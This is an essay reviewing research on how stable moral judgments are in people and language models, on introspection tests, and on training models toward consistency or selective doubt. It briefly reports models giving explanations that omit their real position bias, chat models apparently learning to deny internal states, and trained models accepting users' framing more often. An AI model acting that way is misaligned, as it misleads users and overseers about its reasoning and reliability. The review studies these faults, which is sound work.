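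A model's stated confidence can also stay about the same when its answer changes. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning and then contradicted their correct answers. Three identical assertions raised the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna gave up its answer by 61 percentage points, after adjustment, but its average reported confidence rose by only about 3 points. Unlike a rephrasing, a user's disagreement might be evidence that the answer is wrong. Even so, a user who saw only the reported confidence wouldn't know that the model had changed its answer.

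Users mostly don't see the signals with the best evidence behind them. Companies don't always provide answer probabilities, few people ask the same question 15 times, and some models' reasoning is hidden. Users do see the tone of the explanation, a confidence score if they ask for one, and whether the model chose an option. On moral questions, there is little evidence so far that any of these changes enough to warn a user that a verdict is unstable.

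Access to the hidden signals wouldn't fully solve the problem either. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer about the chairman's praise in every run of the original survey, so more runs or its answer probability would have given little sign that the answer was unstable. The instability appeared only when the researchers reversed the scale.

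## Whether people and models can tell which of their judgments will flip

How confident a person or model is when giving a verdict is one sign of whether they know it could flip. We can also ask them directly whether another wording would change their verdict, and then check. We need to know how well people do on this test, because it would be unfair to call a model incompetent for failing it if people fail it too.

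### Confidence in clear and unclear cases

Two studies in Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) suggest that people's intuitions about particular cases are often stable, and that people have some introspective awareness of this stability. Wright was replying to skeptics who held that nobody can anticipate when an intuition will be unstable.

In both studies, students read short cases in varying orders, answered a yes-or-no question about each and rated their confidence. Each student in the second study read nine cases, some about knowledge and some about morality. In a clear case of knowledge, a woman sees a red apple on her kitchen counter in good light. In a clear case of ignorance, a man gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and it does, although these feelings are right only half the time. In the unclear case, a man has acquired a highly reliable sense of temperature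 without realizing it, and the question is whether he knows the temperature when he forms a correct belief about it.

The students' answers to the unclear case depended on which case they had just read. In the first study, 55% of those who had just read the case of ignorance said that the man knew the temperature, compared with 40% of those who had just read the case of knowledge. In the second study, the figures were 84% and 57%.

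Andow explains that the students' confidence strongly predicted which cases had unstable yes-or-no answers. We want a model's confidence to do the same, but this test was fairly easy, because anyone who can tell a puzzling case from an obvious one will be less confident about the puzzling one. It is harder to tell which of several puzzling cases would get a different answer if worded differently.

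The ratings also do little to predict who will flip on a given case. Suppose 100 people are 95% confident about the apple and none would flip, but they are 70% confident about the temperature and 20 would flip. Their lower confidence about the temperature correctly identifies it as the less stable case. But if the 20 were no less confident than the other 80, none of them could have known from their confidence that they would flip.

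It is also unclear how unstable the temperature case is. When other researchers repeated the first study's comparison with a larger sample, they found a similar gap, 57% versus 41%. When they repeated the second study's comparison, the gap shrank from 27 points to 3, which could easily be due to chance. If answers to that version are steady, low confidence in them would reflect how strange the case is rather than knowledge that the answers would flip.

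### Philosophers with settled views

Philosophers should know their own views on famous dilemmas better than students do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases, the switch case and one in which the character either pushed someone in front of the trolley or dropped them there through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

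Participants who judged the switch case second were more likely to give it the same rating as the case before it. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants rated pushing and switching equally, compared with 45% when it came second. For dropping and switching, the figures were 46% and 70%. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

Wording also affected both groups. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

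Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider how they might respond to variants of the case or to other descriptions of it, which is almost telling them to look for flips. This group took up to twice as long as the others, but its order and framing effects were no smaller.

Near the end, the researchers asked philosophers who knew the topic whether they had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment. Forty percent of all the philosophers said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. But order affected their ratings at least as much as it affected other philosophers' ratings. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share of equal ratings shifted by 30 points, from 26% to 56%, compared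 with 10 points among the remaining philosophers. That comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that expertise helped.

This is the best evidence that people can be wrong about how stable their judgments are. However, each participant saw the trolley cases in only one order, so the researchers could compare groups but not tell which individuals would have flipped. The comparisons among philosophers were also small enough to miss a modest benefit of having a stable opinion.

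The question about stability was also broad. In this study, order made no detectable difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order and 62% in the other). A philosopher who claimed a stable opinion may therefore have been right about the principle but wrong about the cases. However, in the researchers' 2012 study, the figures were 62% and 46%, so order may sometimes affect endorsement of the principle too.

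Critics of the 2012 study objected that its order effects might be updating effects, in which participants change their judgments because they learned something from the earlier cases. The researchers replied that experts who already know these cases are unlikely to learn much by reading them again in a short experiment.

Another objection was that experts should remember what they think. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for 20 years doesn't need to form a new intuition about it. If the order of the cases sways a philosopher, perhaps that philosopher never had a settled view and knows it. The instability would then do little harm, provided the philosopher didn't base a theory on those intuitions.

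The 2015 questions about familiarity and stability partly address this objection, since the philosophers who claimed settled views did no better. But people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, so some may have said "yes" without believing it. It would be more informative to ask philosophers how likely they were to change a particular rating, after assuring them that many people do.

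### The same people a week later

Researchers have to follow individuals to see whether people know which of their verdicts will change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong came closer to this by having the same people judge six dilemmas up to three times, about a week apart. The table shows how often a rating crossed the midpoint of the scale between sessions.

| Dilemma | First to second session | Second to third session |
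|---|---|---|
| Gas | 20% | 16% |
| Shark | 16% | 17% |
| Expedition | 16% | 15% |
| Baby | 12% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 10% | 7% |
| Transplant | 8% | 6% |

The three least stable dilemmas were the same both times. Some of this agreement is automatic, because one unusual answer in the second session can produce a reversal in both columns. Still, the large difference in stability between the gas and transplant dilemmas suggests that a judge could learn to recognize which kinds of dilemma are unstable.

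Participants showed little sign of knowing when they had changed their minds. More than half had reversed at least one judgment between the first two sessions, but only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds about any of them. Some of those who reported a change hadn't changed any ratings. This is an imperfect test of self-knowledge because the researchers asked only about changes caused by thought or discussion, so someone who noticed changing an answer for no particular reason couldn't have reported it.

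Past behavior was a better predictor. If someone had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions, the odds that they would reverse it again were about five times as high. An unusual answer in the second session could explain part of this effect too. Most people who reversed themselves did so on only one or two of the six dilemmas, so believing that their judgment was generally steady wouldn't tell them which verdicts would flip.

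The researchers didn't measure confidence or ask people to predict their later answers. One more question, asking how likely participants were to switch sides the following week, would have directly tested whether they could predict their own changes of mind.

### Stable disagreements and unstable people

Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, argues that experimental philosophers have overestimated how unstable intuitions are. In a shorter post, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, he lists effects that once seemed convincing but failed to replicate. Washing one's hands, drinking something disgusting or sitting near a hand sanitizer does not appear to change people's moral judgments. He also notes that order effects in cases about knowledge failed to replicate.

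In his replies to readers, Knobe distinguishes studies that change the participant's surroundings from studies that change the text of the case or question. The failures involve effects of surroundings, while in one large project about 90% of the studies that changed the text replicated. Some of those changes may have altered something relevant, so the figure doesn't measure flips, but neither it nor the failures give any reason to expect that verdicts will stay the same when a case is reworded.

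Knobe's claim is also about patterns across groups of people. When he reanalyzed a large cross-cultural study, he found that 47% of participants thought free will was possible in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 53% thought it wasn't. That split could stay the same from week to week even if many individuals switched sides.

In one explanation that Knobe discusses, different psychological processes pull the same person toward opposite answers, and the person notices the conflict but can't observe the processes behind it. If this is right, feeling torn would be a useful sign that a verdict could easily change, even for someone who didn't know what might change it. It would also explain how Wright's students could be less confident about the unclear case without being able to predict the effect of order.

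The human standard for comparison is therefore modest. People seem to recognize some kinds of cases in which their judgments are less reliable, but their general claims to have stable views are a poor guide to whether their judgments will flip.

### Asking a model what it would answer

Researchers test whether a model can predict its own responses by describing a prompt and asking the model how it would respond. They then run that prompt in a new conversation and compare the response with the prediction. To study flips, they could ask the model for its verdict under one wording and a prediction of its verdict under another.

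A correct prediction isn't enough to show that a model has special knowledge of itself. Almost anyone familiar with chatbots could predict that a model would refuse to push the stranger off the bridge, for example. Researchers therefore ask a second model to predict the first model's answers too. If the first model predicts its own answers better than the second model does with the same outside information, it may have what philosophers call privileged access, the special relationship we have with our own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognize in yourself without watching how you behave.

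In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. The models predicted their own behavior better than other models did after training on the same facts about that behavior. The researchers concluded that models have privileged access to their own behavior.

### A model and its near twin

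Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out a problem with that conclusion. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If two models each predicted the other's answers by giving their own, each would predict itself better than the other model could, even though neither had introspected.

To separate introspection from similarity, Song and colleagues compared models with nearly identical ones, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting points. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the first experiment, the models judged pairs of sentences that differed slightly, and only one sentence in each pair was grammatical.

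The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences,

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

For the other measure, they asked questions such as which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. When a question included both sentences, they averaged the results over the two orders. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

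One model's answers matched another's direct preferences better when the two models were more similar, but the study detected no further improvement when they were the same model. The models understood the questions, because they did better than chance on both measures. But the two measures often disagreed, with agreement beyond chance of only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means they always agree.

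A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no evidence of privileged access. If moral verdicts work the same way, a model asked whether its verdict would flip may describe what similar models tend to do, and any of those models could describe this equally well. But grammar is very different from moral judgment, and the researchers needed access to models' internal probabilities, so they couldn't test most commercial models.

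*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) used a similar comparison to test whether models know their own sampling temperature. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether the temperature had been high or low. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of the same model judging the prompt and sentence separately, and with that of a different model judging them. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model's reports followed the style of the sentence more than the actual temperature, and outside models could judge the temperature just as well.

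*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help others predict what the models will do. In every model family, these explanations improved predictions more than substitutes written by models from other families that had given the same answer. This included Gemma 3, which doesn't generate a separate reasoning trace to draw on. However, because every substitute came from a different family, the study doesn't rule out Song's simpler explanation that similar models understand each other better.

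*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews these studies and concludes that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling other models, which it attributes to their access to the concepts they have learned. But it also concludes that the studies don't show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

A model's explanation may also leave out the reason for a flip. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the correct answer came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt. The models began to favor the first option but generally gave other reasons for their choices. A model that doesn't mention its position bias when explaining an answer may also fail to predict what will happen when someone swaps the options.

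### Noticing an injected thought

In some newer experiments, researchers change the model's internal activity directly, so they know what there is to detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses patterns of activity that represent concepts such as "bread". The researchers add one of these patterns while the model processes a prompt, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In other runs, they ask the same questions without injecting anything.

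In one test, the open model Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of the injections and correctly named the concept in 4.6%, with no false alarms. Before chat training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports were useless. A judge's confidence is useless in the same way if it is equally low on every case.

The chat model may detect more than it usually reports. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suggest that when models learn to refuse, they also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states.

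This is evidence of a limited ability to monitor internal states, but predicting a flip is a different task. An injected pattern is detectable as something unusual because it doesn't fit the rest of the prompt, while a dilemma that lists its options in one order has nothing out of place. To predict a flip, the model would need to work out how it would respond to a prompt it hasn't received.

### A direct test of moral flips

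No published study appears to have asked models to predict which of their own moral judgments will flip. The experiment would be fairly simple, and the studies above suggest which controls it needs.

The researchers would begin with about 2,000 new forced-choice dilemmas, ranging from easy to hard, so that models couldn't rely on remembered discussions of famous cases. They would write a second version of each by swapping the options or making a small edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's instructions for surface edits, which limit each edit to about 10% of the text, would be a good starting point. People would then check that nothing morally relevant had changed.

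Next, the researchers would run each version 20 times, in new conversations. They would count a flip when the majority verdict reversed and the two versions differed by at least 40 percentage points. If a model were evenly divided under both wordings, chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. This would take 80,000 answers per model for each kind of change.

In separate conversations, the researchers would show the model the original dilemma and its usual verdict, describe the planned change (for example, that the options would appear in the opposite order), and ask how likely the verdict was to reverse. They wouldn't show the model the new version, because it could then answer the new question instead of predicting the reversal.

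AUROC is a better measure here than the share of correct predictions, which would be misleading. If 10% of the verdicts flip, a model that always predicts "no flip" will be right 90% of the time without identifying a single fragile verdict, but its AUROC will be only 0.5.

The same task would go to several other predictors.

| Predictor | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The same model, told that another model gave the verdict | Whether it matters that the model thinks the verdict is its own |
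| A near twin | Whether a similar model can predict the flips equally well |
| A model from another family | Whether the flips are predictable from the dilemma alone |
| Disagreement among repeated runs of the original | Whether simply rerunning the prompt works better |

Suppose the model predicts which of its own judgments will flip with an AUROC of 0.75, while its near twin predicts the same flips with 0.74 and an unrelated model with 0.65. The model can usefully warn that a judgment may flip, but there is little evidence that it has privileged access to its own tendencies. If its twin scored only 0.65, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

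The test needs enough dilemmas to detect such differences. An AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 with 200 dilemmas and 40 flips, and about 0.03 with 2,000 dilemmas and 400 flips.

A judge can be competent without privileged access. Christensen's sleepless doctor can be careful without inspecting her own mental processes, because she knows that tired doctors make mistakes. Similarly, a model could express doubt about the dilemmas that tend to produce flips, even if it had learned which ones they are from studies of other models. The model's own score measures whether it can tell which of its judgments will flip, and the comparison with a near twin shows where that ability comes from.

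The researchers should also include exact repetitions of the original dilemma and versions that change a morally relevant fact. If a model's predictions about its own judgments are accurate, it should predict few reversals for exact repetitions and more when the new facts favor the other option. If it predicts almost no reversals in any condition, it may only have learned to describe itself as consistent.

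The prediction itself could be sensitive to wording. The researchers could test this by sometimes asking for the chance that the verdict will reverse and sometimes for the chance that it will hold. The two answers should add up to 100%. If a model gives a 20% chance of reversal and a 50% chance of holding, neither number is a dependable warning.

People could take a version of the same test. They would judge a smaller set of dilemmas, predict which of their verdicts would change, and judge the rephrased or reordered versions a week later, when they would be less likely to remember their first answers. Another group would judge the original versions twice, to measure how often verdicts change when the dilemmas stay the same. This would give a much better human standard than asking philosophers whether their opinions are stable.

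Finally, the researchers should examine the answers models give when nobody asks for a prediction. In the injection experiments, Gemma 3 and the larger Qwen3 both detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention that an injection was possible. A model might likewise identify fragile verdicts when an experimenter asks about them but give users no warning. To test this, the researchers could compare the model's predictions with its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas and check whether those answers express more doubt where the model predicted a flip.

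## Training and prompting models to be consistent or to admit doubt

Developers can try to make a model give the same verdict however someone words the question, or they can have it warn users when a verdict is fragile. Consistency would be fairer, since two employees who describe the same problem in different orders shouldn't get opposite advice. But it can also make fragile verdicts harder to find, because contradictory answers are one of the few warnings a user can get.

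### Rewarding good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether training a model to argue well about moral dilemmas would also make it judge them well.

The training dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model, Gemma 4 31B, found 185 dilemmas in these novels and translated each into logic, as a description of the situation and two duties. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then tested whether the character could fulfill either duty but not both. For example, a man with no money can steal bread for a starving child or obey the law, but he can't do both. The check removed stories with an easy compromise and left 156 dilemmas, but it couldn't determine which duty mattered more.

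The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Gemma 4 4B, as follows:

1. The model argues for a resolution of the dilemma from one of five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. It writes eight answers.
2. The same model compares the answers two at a time and picks the better argument. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and the model judges each pair in both orders.
3. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
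4. The wins, losses and ties give each answer a strength score, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write answers like the strongest ones.

The strength scores come from a formula that allows for ties. If two answers have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability that the first wins is

exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + *ν* exp(*s*₂)),

where *ν* is greater than 1. If *ν* were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The researchers subtracted a penalty from answers that were longer than others in the group, then compared each answer's result with the average of the other seven.

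The reward depended only on the model's own rating of its arguments. Training gave the model no information about which resolution was right and did not reward it for keeping its verdict when the options in a dilemma were swapped, so any improvement in that consistency was a side effect.

Training changed the model's wording. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the ethical standpoint, while "because" and "although" became rarer. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under four of the five standpoints, so the wording didn't simply become more dogmatic.

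### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model on the ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, on ELEPHANT's advice posts, and on MORABLES, which asks for the moral of a fable. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in the prompt, choosing different examples for MoralChoice and ELEPHANT to target the fault each test measures.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
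|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are swapped | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Model sides with both narrators of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not compared |

After training, the model flipped its verdict less than half as often and rarely hedged. But it still sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before. It was also more likely to answer within the user's assumptions without questioning them, and it did slightly worse on the fables.

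The evidence that training failed to improve the model's judgment is stronger than the evidence that training made it worse. The loss on fables was only 3.1 percentage points, and finding the moral of a fable is quite different from deciding what someone should do. The models graded their own answers for hedging and framing. When Gemma 4 31B graded the same answers, the trained model accepted the user's framing in 58.6% of replies, up from 54.3%. The two sets of grades gave very different rates of accepting the user's framing, but both showed an increase. The researchers also trained only one size of model, and trained each version only once.

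Some of the fall in flips may reflect less random variation between runs rather than less sensitivity to order. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and didn't subtract the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated. When the model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order more often after training, in 38.5% of pairs compared with 29.9% before.

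The worked-example results suggest that an order test is fairly easy to pass. The targeted examples reduced flips more than training did and made the model less likely to side with both narrators. But they greatly increased its acceptance of the user's framing, and the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. Even randomly chosen examples lowered the flip rate on ambiguous dilemmas to 4.3%, although they raised it on clear-cut ones from 1.2% to 4.4%. With the random examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of its replies.

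De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premises available, which are the ones in the prompt. The worked examples fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

A more consistent model can be harder to check. Suppose a model flips on 14 of 100 yes-or-no dilemmas when someone swaps the order of the options, so on each of the 14 it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Training then makes it settle on one verdict per dilemma without making it better at telling which is correct, and it settles on the right one in seven cases. Its accuracy on the 14 is still 50%, but a user who asked in both orders would have caught all 14 before training and will now catch none. The researchers warn that consistency checks would hide the risk in a model like theirs.

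It is less clear whether their model lost any useful expressions of doubt. Users lost a real warning if it used to hedge mainly where its verdicts were fragile, but very little if it hedged indiscriminately. The study measured hedging and order flips on different tests, so the results don't show which was the case. The trained model also recognized ambiguity in the MoralChoice dilemmas slightly more often than before (19.1%, up from 16.0%).

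### Switching off parts of the network

Another approach is to make a model less certain on purpose. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dropouts in Confidence*, testing 32 open models on self-driving-car dilemmas like Takemoto's. While the models were answering, the researchers randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the connections in the attention layers, which control how much each word in a prompt affects the model's processing of the others. Developers normally use this technique, called dropout, during training.

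The researchers started each answer with the word "Case" and read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2". They did this for 1,000 dilemmas in each of nine categories, such as young against old, and divided the models' uncertainty into two parts:

total entropy = conditional entropy + mutual information.

Conditional entropy is the model's average uncertainty about a single dilemma. Mutual information measures how much its choice depends on which dilemma it is given. Total entropy is the entropy of its average answer across all the dilemmas.

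| Imaginary model | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for "Case 1" on every dilemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 95% for "Case 1" on half, 95% for "Case 2" on the rest | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The second model has a much higher total entropy, but it is just as sure of each verdict as the first.

Dropout changed the real models in the same direction. Total entropy and mutual information rose, but conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were about as confident about individual dilemmas as before.

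Dropout brought most models' preferences closer to people's. The researchers estimated nine preferences for each model from 10,000 other dilemmas and calculated their distance from those of people in the Moral Machine experiment. With 10% dropout, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models. It fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 1.81 to 1.30 for the small Qwen3 1.7B. Models whose mutual information rose more also tended to move closer to people's preferences.

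Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can bring models closer to human moral intuitions. But dropout did not make the models less confident in individual verdicts, so it may instead have weakened biases such as answering "Case 1" whatever the dilemma. Such a bias could strongly distort the measured preferences if the dilemmas had the same unbalanced slots that Oh and Demberg found in Takemoto's data. Some of the rise in mutual information could also be noise, because switching off different connections for different dilemmas can make the answers vary more from one dilemma to the next.

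Even a perfect match with human preferences wouldn't show that a model's confidence reflects how reliable its verdicts are. Its confidence would have to fall most on the verdicts that flip, and the study didn't record which ones did. The researchers relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "Option A" and "Option B", but only to check whether dropout still brought the models' preferences closer to people's, which it mostly did. Adding randomness can make a model's choices less predictable without making it any better at identifying close calls. Kwon and colleagues say that models should ideally learn uncertainty from their training data, and that more variable choices could be undesirable when the stakes are high.

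Dropout might be more useful as a test. A developer could run one dilemma 20 times with different connections switched off and count how often the verdict changed. If dropout changes the same verdicts that rewording does, developers could use it to find fragile verdicts without rewording the dilemmas. A separate experiment would need to check whether the two methods agree.

### Asking in several wordings

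A more direct way to find fragile verdicts is to ask the question in several wordings and report how well the answers agree. Software could do this whenever a user asks for moral advice.

Suppose an employee asks whether to report a colleague who leaves early to care for his father but records full hours. The software writes four versions of the question and checks that they contain the same facts. It makes two copies of each version, one listing "report him" first and the other listing "don't report him" first, then runs each of the eight prompts three times, using a new conversation for each run. The table shows how many runs recommend reporting him.

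| Version | "Report him" first | "Don't report him" first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Of the 24 answers, 13 (54%) recommend reporting the colleague. The software should tell the employee that the model only slightly favors reporting and that its verdict depends mostly on which option comes first, because the 54% figure alone would hide the effect of order.

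Getting the same verdict from a few wordings is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. If a fifth of all possible rewordings would reverse a verdict, there is a 33% chance that five randomly chosen ones would all leave it unchanged. The chance is 11% with ten rewordings and about 1% with 20.

The procedure is also expensive, since this example needs 24 answers instead of one. The software could save money by asking once in each order and continuing only if the verdicts disagreed. If that happened for 14% of questions, the software would need an average of about five answers per question. But this shortcut would miss verdicts that stay the same when the options change places but flip after some other change.

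Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested a method that adds a neutral sentence on a related topic before a question and leaves the question's wording unchanged. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, then measured how much the answers changed.

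The researchers tested 16 models on mathematics, factual questions and code to see how well this measure separated right answers from wrong ones. They compared it with agreement among repeated runs, agreement among paraphrases and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for four of their six tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Added sentences | Repeated runs | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
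|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Short factual questions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| High school statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Added sentences worked best on all four tests, though on some they were only slightly better than running the same prompt repeatedly. Paraphrasing did a little worse than repeated runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a model sometimes change the question's meaning, so the software in the timesheet example would need a reliable check on its rewordings. Stated confidence was almost useless, unlike in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test.

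These scores measure accuracy on questions that were not moral dilemmas. A neutral sentence is also harder to write for a moral question. For example, putting "Many families eat dinner together" before a story about a mother who went out without making dinner hints that she owed her children a meal.

Every version of this procedure misses errors that a model repeats under every variation. Wu and colleagues found questions on which models kept giving the same wrong answer whatever sentence came first. Moral advice has a similar problem when every wording comes from one person's account. If a daughter describes a quarrel with her mother and software rewords her story 20 times, a model that sides with narrators will clear her every time. Software could also write the mother's version, but it would have to guess her reasons, which might change the facts. Even then, a bias toward inaction could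 go undetected, because it doesn't depend on who tells the story.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. When announcing it, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement with skill and nuance. The newsletter writer rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, quotes a passage about trying to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". Metaethical positions are views about what morality is, such as whether there are moral facts. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, also lists being calibrated among the constitution's honesty standards.

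Being unsure which moral theory is right is different from recognizing that a verdict is fragile. A model could divide its confidence sensibly between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics and still change its verdict on a family quarrel when someone reworded the story. It could also be unsure about the theories but rightly confident about a case on which they agree.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty under the new version. By default, they should approach questions objectively and not adopt a perspective just because they think the user wants to hear it, which is close to what ELEPHANT tests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage instructing the model to help users reflect, for example on whether they might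 regret sending an angry email, without deciding for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Taken at face value, both companies' standards call for doubt about a verdict that would change if the options were reordered. The companies could measure discrimination to check whether their models express that doubt.

### Doubt that helps someone decide

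A common objection is that moral humility makes for bad advice. Someone who has to decide by tomorrow whether to report a colleague gets little help from hearing that the question is complex and reasonable people disagree. If developers reward models for expressing doubt, the easiest way for a model to get the reward is to say that in every answer. ELEPHANT treats hedged advice as a fault.

The objection is right about constant hedging, which doesn't tell the user which verdicts are fragile. The best reply is that a model should express doubt selectively. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 verdicts would flip. If the model hedges on only 25, including 16 of the fragile ones, most of its warnings are justified. Only 4 of its 75 firm verdicts would flip, which is about 5% instead of 20%, so the user can rely more on a firm answer.

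Rewarding a model for directness is risky because a score that penalizes every hedged answer improves when the model stops being evasive, but also when it stops giving warnings that users need.

An uncertain model can still give useful advice. In the timesheet example, it could tell the user that it leans slightly toward reporting the colleague but that the case is close, and suggest talking to him first. That step makes sense whichever verdict is right, and it might reveal that their manager already knows. When no such step is available and the person has to choose immediately, a warning that the case is close can do little more than stop them from treating the answer as clear.

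We also don't know how much people would heed a model's admission of doubt. Krügel and colleagues tested only advice that took a clear side, so their experiments can't show whether expressing doubt would have weakened its influence.

Developers could use the flips to train a model to express doubt selectively. They would ask about each dilemma in several wordings, record whether the verdict changed, and reward the model for expressing low confidence if it did and high confidence otherwise. This doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. It also gives the model a target for each dilemma, which might avoid the problem in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, where models learned to express indecision but often in the wrong cases.

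The training would probably change which verdicts flip, so developers would have to keep measuring the flips. They would also need to train on a wide range of rewordings and retellings, because a model trained only on swapped options might learn to express doubt about close calls between two listed options, yet remain fully confident when it sides with whoever is telling the story.
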